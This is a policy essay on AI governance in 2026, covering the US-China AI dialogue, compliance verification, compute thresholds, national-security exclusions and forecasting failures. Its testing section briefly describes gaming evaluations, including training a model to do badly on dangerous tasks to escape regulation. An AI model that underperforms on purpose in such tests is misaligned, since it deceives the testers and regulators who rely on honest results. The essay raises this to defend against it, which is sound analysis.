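In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. The White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both, so the agreement is better supported than most of what either side has said about AI.

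The channel is still mostly an outline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

A near miss in 2026 shows what such a channel could and couldn't do. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon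 declined to comment. Wang suggests the story led to the channel, because trade talks began two days later. But neither government has linked the two, and Bessent had been discussing AI risks with China since May. A hotline wouldn't have caught the chatbot's mistake, but it might have helped Washington explain itself if the soldiers had boarded the ship.

On 10 November, Bessent set out a larger agenda in which the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In one sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,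 Bessent says* (2026), he described the promise as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out a single drone choosing a single target.

China's published account contains no such military promise. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says only that the countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work nine days after the meeting. It is therefore best to treat the agreement as a shared statement of principle that one government has described more ambitiously than the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

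### Interests that could support a deal

Neither the US nor China wants terrorists or criminals to have AI that can design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University, who have met in an unofficial US-China dialogue since 2019, explore whether the two countries could coordinate against this threat. China has another reason to cooperate. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor describes Beijing's fear that American companies will develop powerful hacking models and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

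The most useful Chinese concession would be to stop publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. China's draft export controls of October suggest it may do this for its own reasons. Washington would presumably have to offer something in return, such as early warnings about flaws that American models find in software both countries use. But a deal that covered only "non-state" groups would still let China give a model to Russia. Proxies would also be a problem, because each side would call the other's proxies criminals and deny having any of its own.

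Human control of nuclear weapons is an easier subject because neither government wants to let software start a nuclear war. For the same reason, a promise to keep humans in control changes little by itself. It could become more useful if officials discussed harder cases, such as a president who has five minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of an attack. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on the system's mistake.

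Some disputes stay outside the talks. According to Wang, the American trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September. China also objects to letting one side alone define a serious threat to national security. This matters for the incident channel because a government that alone decides what counts as an incident can use an alert to make an accusation.

### Checking compliance

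Promises about AI differ greatly in how easily the other side can check them.

| Promise | How a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish dangerous models | Watch public websites and test new releases | Private transfers to a friendly government |
| Not to train models above an agreed size | Satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Smuggled chips, more efficient training |
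| To report serious incidents | Compare reports with incidents that come to light later | Incidents that stay secret |
| To keep humans in control of weapons | Published doctrine, observed exercises | Most of what the software does |

Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 24 chips that hold an uncompressed copy of Kimi K3 need about 34 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets. Inspectors could therefore find a frontier project much more easily than they could find an intelligence service running an existing model.

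They wouldn't have to examine every chip. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could check the snapshots against the developer's account of its training. If a developer breaks the rules on a share f of its chips and inspectors pick n at random, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

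If a developer commits violations on 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who check a sample of 300 chips will catch it 95 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips, but smuggled chips would not be on it.

Inspections also expose secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the developer has complied. Both governments would have to trust that system, and it is hard to see whose model they would both accept after a year of accusations about distillation and hidden backdoors.

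Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty can't rein in AI, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This understates the treaty's success, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine do today. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a better objection. It points out that nuclear controls were enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that they still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training frontier models, but not for using published ones.

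### Preparing before a capability becomes common

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help people carry out very destructive attacks, but argues that trying to keep it from them indefinitely is unrealistic and leads towards authoritarian controls. She thinks restrictions mainly delay access. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she calls the interval between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and says society should use it to prepare.

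As training gets cheaper, preventing others from building a given model would require increasingly intrusive controls. At the estimated rate of improvement in training efficiency, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,400 in two years and 190 in four. A government trying to stop others from training it would at first have to monitor a few large companies, and later every university and medium-sized business with a server room. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They recommend measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage.

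A hospital could avoid harm by disconnecting old equipment from the internet, defend itself by patching software quickly, and limit damage by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes "defensive AI" that learns what normal network activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual. Such a system could help the many organisations with nobody on duty at night, but it will sometimes block a doctor who logs in at an unusual hour.

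How much of this fits into the interval depends on the measure. The times below are rough estimates.

| Harm | Preparation | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Use the new model to find flaws, then patch them | Days to months |
| Cyberattack | Test backups and practise working without computers | Weeks |
| Cyberattack | Replace equipment that no longer receives updates | Years |
| Biological attack | Update DNA screening to recognise redesigned toxins | Months |
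| Biological attack | Monitor sewage for new pathogens, stockpile protective masks | Years |
| Election fakes | Agree who will check a fake and publish the correction | Weeks |

### Whether a few months are enough

Open-weight models in mid-2026 lagged the frontier by roughly four to seven months in cyber tests. That is enough time for a large software company to fix the flaws a new model has found, as selected companies did with Claude Mythos Preview, but not for slower work such as replacing equipment. A hospital that replaces a tenth of its equipment each year will replace about 4 percent in five months. Commey's model of delay suggests that faster repairs help more than a longer wait.

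The short interval is less discouraging if defenders prepare before a particular model appears. Quick patching, separate backups and trained staff will help against next year's models too. If the NCSC is right that established good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen by November, many victims had years to prepare. The interval and any early access for defenders matter most for problems that defenders can find only with the new model.

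Defenders probably have more time in biology. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had good models and still mostly failed, so wide access to a model doesn't immediately enable its users to make a pathogen. But many of the defences take years to build, and a vaccine or a sewage-monitoring network is hard to improvise once an outbreak has begun.

Money is the other constraint. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that security policy should focus more on hardening and monitoring systems than on denying adversaries compute. But much of the benefit of hardening and monitoring goes to people who don't pay for it. If a water company delays a security upgrade, its customers bear most of the harm from an attack, so without subsidies or legal duties, the weakest organisations probably won't use the interval to improve their security.

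Unlike deterrence and agreements, resilience doesn't require defenders to know who the attacker is. A working backup is equally useful against Russian intelligence, a North Korean thief and an unidentified criminal. Resilience works best against cyberattacks, and it helps against foreign propaganda if officials or journalists can correct a fake quickly. It does less against a state's conventional weapons, against which China's and Russia's neighbours still depend on military deterrence.

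None of the three approaches does much for people whose own government uses AI to watch them. Iran won't sign an agreement to stop identifying unveiled women, and a threat to sabotage frontier AI projects doesn't deter a government from running a camera network. Sanctions can pressure the foreign companies that supply the equipment. Encrypted messaging protects people's messages from interception, but not from an officer who makes them unlock their phones.

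## What existing frameworks foresaw and missed

Defenders can prepare for a capability before adversaries have it only if somebody notices it early. Governments and companies already had treaties, laws and regular assessments that might have provided that warning. Most of these work for the cases they were designed for, but each depends on an assumption that AI has made less reliable.

| Framework | Assumption | Case that strained it |
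|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty system | Dangerous material is scarce and inspectors can count it | Published weights, which anyone can copy |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members can list dangerous goods and license each export | ARTEX, a free attack tool from a non-member |
| Training-compute thresholds | More training makes a more dangerous model | Kimi K2, GLM-5 and the protein model ESM3 |
| Laboratories' safety frameworks | The developer controls who can use the capability | GLM-5.3, a rival's near-equivalent of Mythos Preview |
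| EU AI Act and Council of Europe convention | Other law will govern national security | None in Europe yet; the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the problem |
| Annual intelligence assessments | A year's warning is enough | Claude Mythos Preview, released weeks after the 2026 edition |

### Counting material and listing goods

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find, so material diverted to a secret programme leaves a gap in the accounts. The same method would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays where it was.

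The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters anticipated that the same technology could have civilian and military uses, as AI does. They promised states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. Gomes proposes a similar body for AI, using chips that let inspectors verify what they are running. This would again give inspectors something to count, but it would need the consent of the states it inspects. States can withdraw that consent, as North Korea did when it left the nuclear treaty in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb.

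The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is closer to the AI case. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member licenses exports under its own law. In 2013, a decade before AI agents could do much hacking, they added systems for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to the lists. Security researchers complained that the wording would also restrict the sharing of information about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted such sharing.

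The Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists don't cover software in the public domain. When ARTEX's developers put their attack tool on GitHub in July 2026, there was no buyer to check and nothing to license. China isn't a member, and Russia, which is, can block changes to the lists because they require consensus. The arrangement can still help against companies that sell closed hacking tools to governments.

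### Thresholds based on training compute

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Regulators like such thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

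A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's earlier open-weight model. That makes about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. Zhipu's record is stranger. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu's GLM-4, from January 2024, took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The far more capable GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, took about 6.8 × 10^24. The threshold therefore covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one, although later training may have taken GLM-5.3 over the line.

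The 10^25 threshold still covers some models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts Kimi K3's active parameters at 104 billion, so training it on slightly more than 16 trillion tokens would take over 10^25 operations, and Moonshot probably used more tokens than that. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, would take about 160 trillion tokens. The California law therefore probably doesn't cover Kimi K3, even though the model worried British and American testers in July.

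The EU AI Act may also leave a gap for smaller biological models such as ESM3, which designs proteins. ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, and anyone can download its smallest version. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they call these assessments subjective and other researchers expect such tools to add little. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and the criteria mention biological sequences. But the model must first count as general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion. ESM3 generates proteins, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it.

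Thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that none bases any duty on how much compute a model uses when it runs. A smaller model that makes many attempts at a problem can sometimes match a larger one that makes a single attempt. Most modifications fall outside the thresholds too. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

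Lawmakers foresaw that the EU AI Act's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models would become outdated, and told the Commission to update it as technology improved. In the spring of 2025 a Commission spokesman said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on updating the threshold. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

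Setting the threshold is difficult partly because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. France and Germany want it higher, to spare their own companies. Regulators might too, to keep the list of covered models short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. But a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall. At the rate of improvement Kembery cites, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 took about 1.4 × 10^24 two years later. One threshold can't both keep the list short and mark the same level of danger over time, which is a good reason to use compute only to decide which models to test.

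### Promises that depend on control

Anthropic published the first AI laboratory safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In such a framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger protections once a model has those capabilities. Gomes cites a finding that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025.

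The frameworks anticipated the dangers fairly well. OpenAI's listed cybersecurity and biological weapons from the start, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public was roughly what its framework would have led readers to expect. But Anthropic could control only its own model, and GLM-5.3 came close to matching it within about five months. The companies' detailed plans for guarding weights also did little to stop customers from using a model's answers to copy it.

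At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. Each company chose its own limits, and nobody could enforce them. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which was the kind of step the commitments called for, but the safeguards that the delay was meant to strengthen barely worked.

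OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is realistic, since holding back a capability that anyone can download protects very few people, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, goes further and considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, so he would concentrate on limiting the damage.

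### What AI law leaves out

The *EU AI Act* (2024) does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. The exclusion therefore covers private contractors as well as armies. Under Article 2(3), the Act also doesn't affect member states' powers over national security. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, justifies the military exclusion partly by citing the EU treaties and the international law that already governs warfare.

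The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a police force and a spy agency use the same software, the Act still covers the police. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does regulate. A single counter-terrorism unit may work on both.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights has two exclusions. A state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence without this condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

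Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exclusion a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because the exclusion has a condition attached. But the convention requires states to report only on how they apply it to public authorities and companies within its scope, so a government could break the condition without having to report the activity.

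The convention anticipates threats to democracy. It requires states to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, and its preamble condemns the use of AI for unlawful surveillance. The exclusions remove much of this protection where the state has the strongest tools. They leave citizens with weaker rules on what their own agencies may do in response to foreign adversaries, though they don't help those adversaries directly, since European law would not bind the Russian army in any case. In the United States, where no general AI law settled the matter, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms on mass surveillance.

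*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions comparable to Europe's across its sample. The excluded agencies may have separate rules, but governments often don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

### One year ahead

The annual assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community covers threats "primarily during the next year". The March 2026 edition, which used information up to 14 March, correctly described China as the most capable competitor in AI. Its chapter on AI noted that AI could influence both attack and defence in cyber operations. Its chapter on cyber threats didn't mention AI, although Anthropic had described a largely automated Chinese cyber campaign four months earlier. Mythos Preview came out in April, the month after the assessment.

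The one-year horizon is only part of the explanation, because the agencies look further ahead when they want to. The same document projects that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts can make that projection because they can count test launches and factories, and a missile takes years to build. They have no comparable way to project an AI model that a company may finish next month. The classified version may be better, but hospitals and state election offices can't use it to plan.

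### Four predictions

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. By November he was saying publicly that China's progress had surprised him, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that both R1 and Kimi K3 were close to the frontier when they came out, and that R1 cost less than a tenth as much to use as its nearest competitor in reasoning. Rescorla estimates that Chinese models have historically lagged by about six months to a year. Schmidt's estimate was therefore far too high for models, though he may also have been thinking of chips and data centres.

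Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did better, writing in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The direction was right, but the "marked rise" it reported came in autumn 2026, after that period had ended. Some earlier growth may have gone unseen, because nobody can tell from a well-written phishing email whether a model wrote it.

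In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027, a word British intelligence analysts use for a probability of 25 to 35 percent. With a few weeks left, no one has publicly reported a real attack of that kind. In tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a well-defended network by itself in 12 out of 12 attempts. The forecast may turn out to be correct about attacks, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what models could do.

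The prediction about elections overstated the threat. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report linked the danger to AI and to that year's elections. Romania did annul a vote, but nobody has shown that AI decided it, and researchers counted only a handful of viral fakes in the British, French and European elections. The ranking covered misinformation and disinformation from any source, so these results don't entirely refute it. Biosecurity experts similarly made too high a forecast when they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial.

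These four predictions suggest that people expect a capability to appear later than it does and to cause harm sooner than it does. Four predictions are too few to prove a pattern, especially since they are among the better known. The pattern would make sense, though, because harm also requires access, skill and a victim, and experts on a technology tend to know less about those.

### Why warnings didn't lead to action

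Some of these failures came from a lack of measurement. Schmidt had no regular public test of Chinese models, and the election experts had no good data on how many votes a fake can change. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, national security practitioners agreed that the US government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, traces this to the way AI developed. Government laboratories led the work on nuclear weapons, but private companies built today's AI models and employ most of the people who understand them.

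The European Commission knew by early 2025 that its AI Act threshold had a problem, and it can change the number without a new law, so measurement doesn't explain the delay. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority in an internal note but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, which matter more for a model like Kimi K2. American officials were even slower to act on rented chips, which a 2009 interpretation left uncontrolled until November 2026.

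Authority is also scattered. In the United States, CAISI tests models, three other agencies issued the warning about distillation, and the Treasury helped write the Commerce Department's rule on rented chips. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead on AI risks across the government, and they want a working group set up to improve coordination between agencies. In Europe, the treaties divide authority between the Commission, which regulates models, and the member states, which each keep control of their own security.

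The last cause is unwillingness to act, which better tests and clearer authority don't fix. The US government approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, then held back for the sake of trade talks. Congress warned about Huawei for years while rural carriers kept buying its equipment. The order against Fable in June 2026 shows that the government can act within a day when it wants to, even on doubtful legal grounds. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination as the main gaps in defence against AI threats. Those are real problems, but officials can also cite them when the actual obstacle is unwillingness to make a decision.

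### Earlier warnings, and how they could fail

Testing models before release is the most developed proposal. Egan and colleagues would keep testing voluntary but have a plan ready to make it compulsory. Testing can be quick: the British and American institutes published results from their joint test of Kimi K3 within a week of its hosted release. They had that week only because Moonshot offered the hosted version before the weights, and a developer that publishes the weights on the first day leaves no time for a test.

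Developers can also game tests. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking, where it came second. The version that people could download ranked far lower. A developer worried about regulation could instead train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing their own tasks, keeping them secret, and repeating them on the version the public gets.

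A government could also decide in advance what it will do when models reach a certain capability, a kind of contingency planning that Egan and colleagues recommend. For example, it might require hospitals to install urgent patches within 48 hours once a model can break into a network like Zero Energy. If it waits for an open-weight model to do so, attackers will already have the capability when the rule takes effect. It would do better to act when the first closed model gains the capability, and to assume that an open-weight model will follow after the shortest estimated lag, four months or about 120 days. If testing takes a week and writing the rule takes 90 days, hospitals have 23 days to prepare. If the rule is already written and takes only 10 days to issue, hospitals have 103 days.

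The capabilities of open models could also be a reason to relax controls, since restricting a hosted model achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable one. A rule based on this reasoning would be easy to abuse. A company could exaggerate how good the open model is, and an adversary could publish a model partly to get the restrictions lifted.

Incident reports are made after the fact. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to property, breaches of fundamental rights and the "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A theft of bank customers' data might count as a breach of rights, but a near miss wouldn't count. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades, and the American system gives pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes. AI companies could report attempted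 misuse under a similar arrangement. This would miss misuse of privately run copies of open models, so hospitals and banks that suffer attacks would have to report too.

Regular forecasts would make it easier to learn from mistakes, provided that forecasters give numbers. A common way to score them is

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the NCSC meant 30 percent for fully automated attacks, it will score 0.09 if none occurs by the end of 2026 and 0.49 if one does. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe, so exaggerating a threat costs them as much as playing it down. They can still look good by choosing easy questions, which is why somebody else should write them.

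Forecasting also requires an office that can reach unwelcome conclusions without being shut down. After each presidential election, American intelligence agencies used to publish *Global Trends*, a forecast covering about the next twenty years. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence closed the group that wrote it, accusing the group of pursuing a political agenda.
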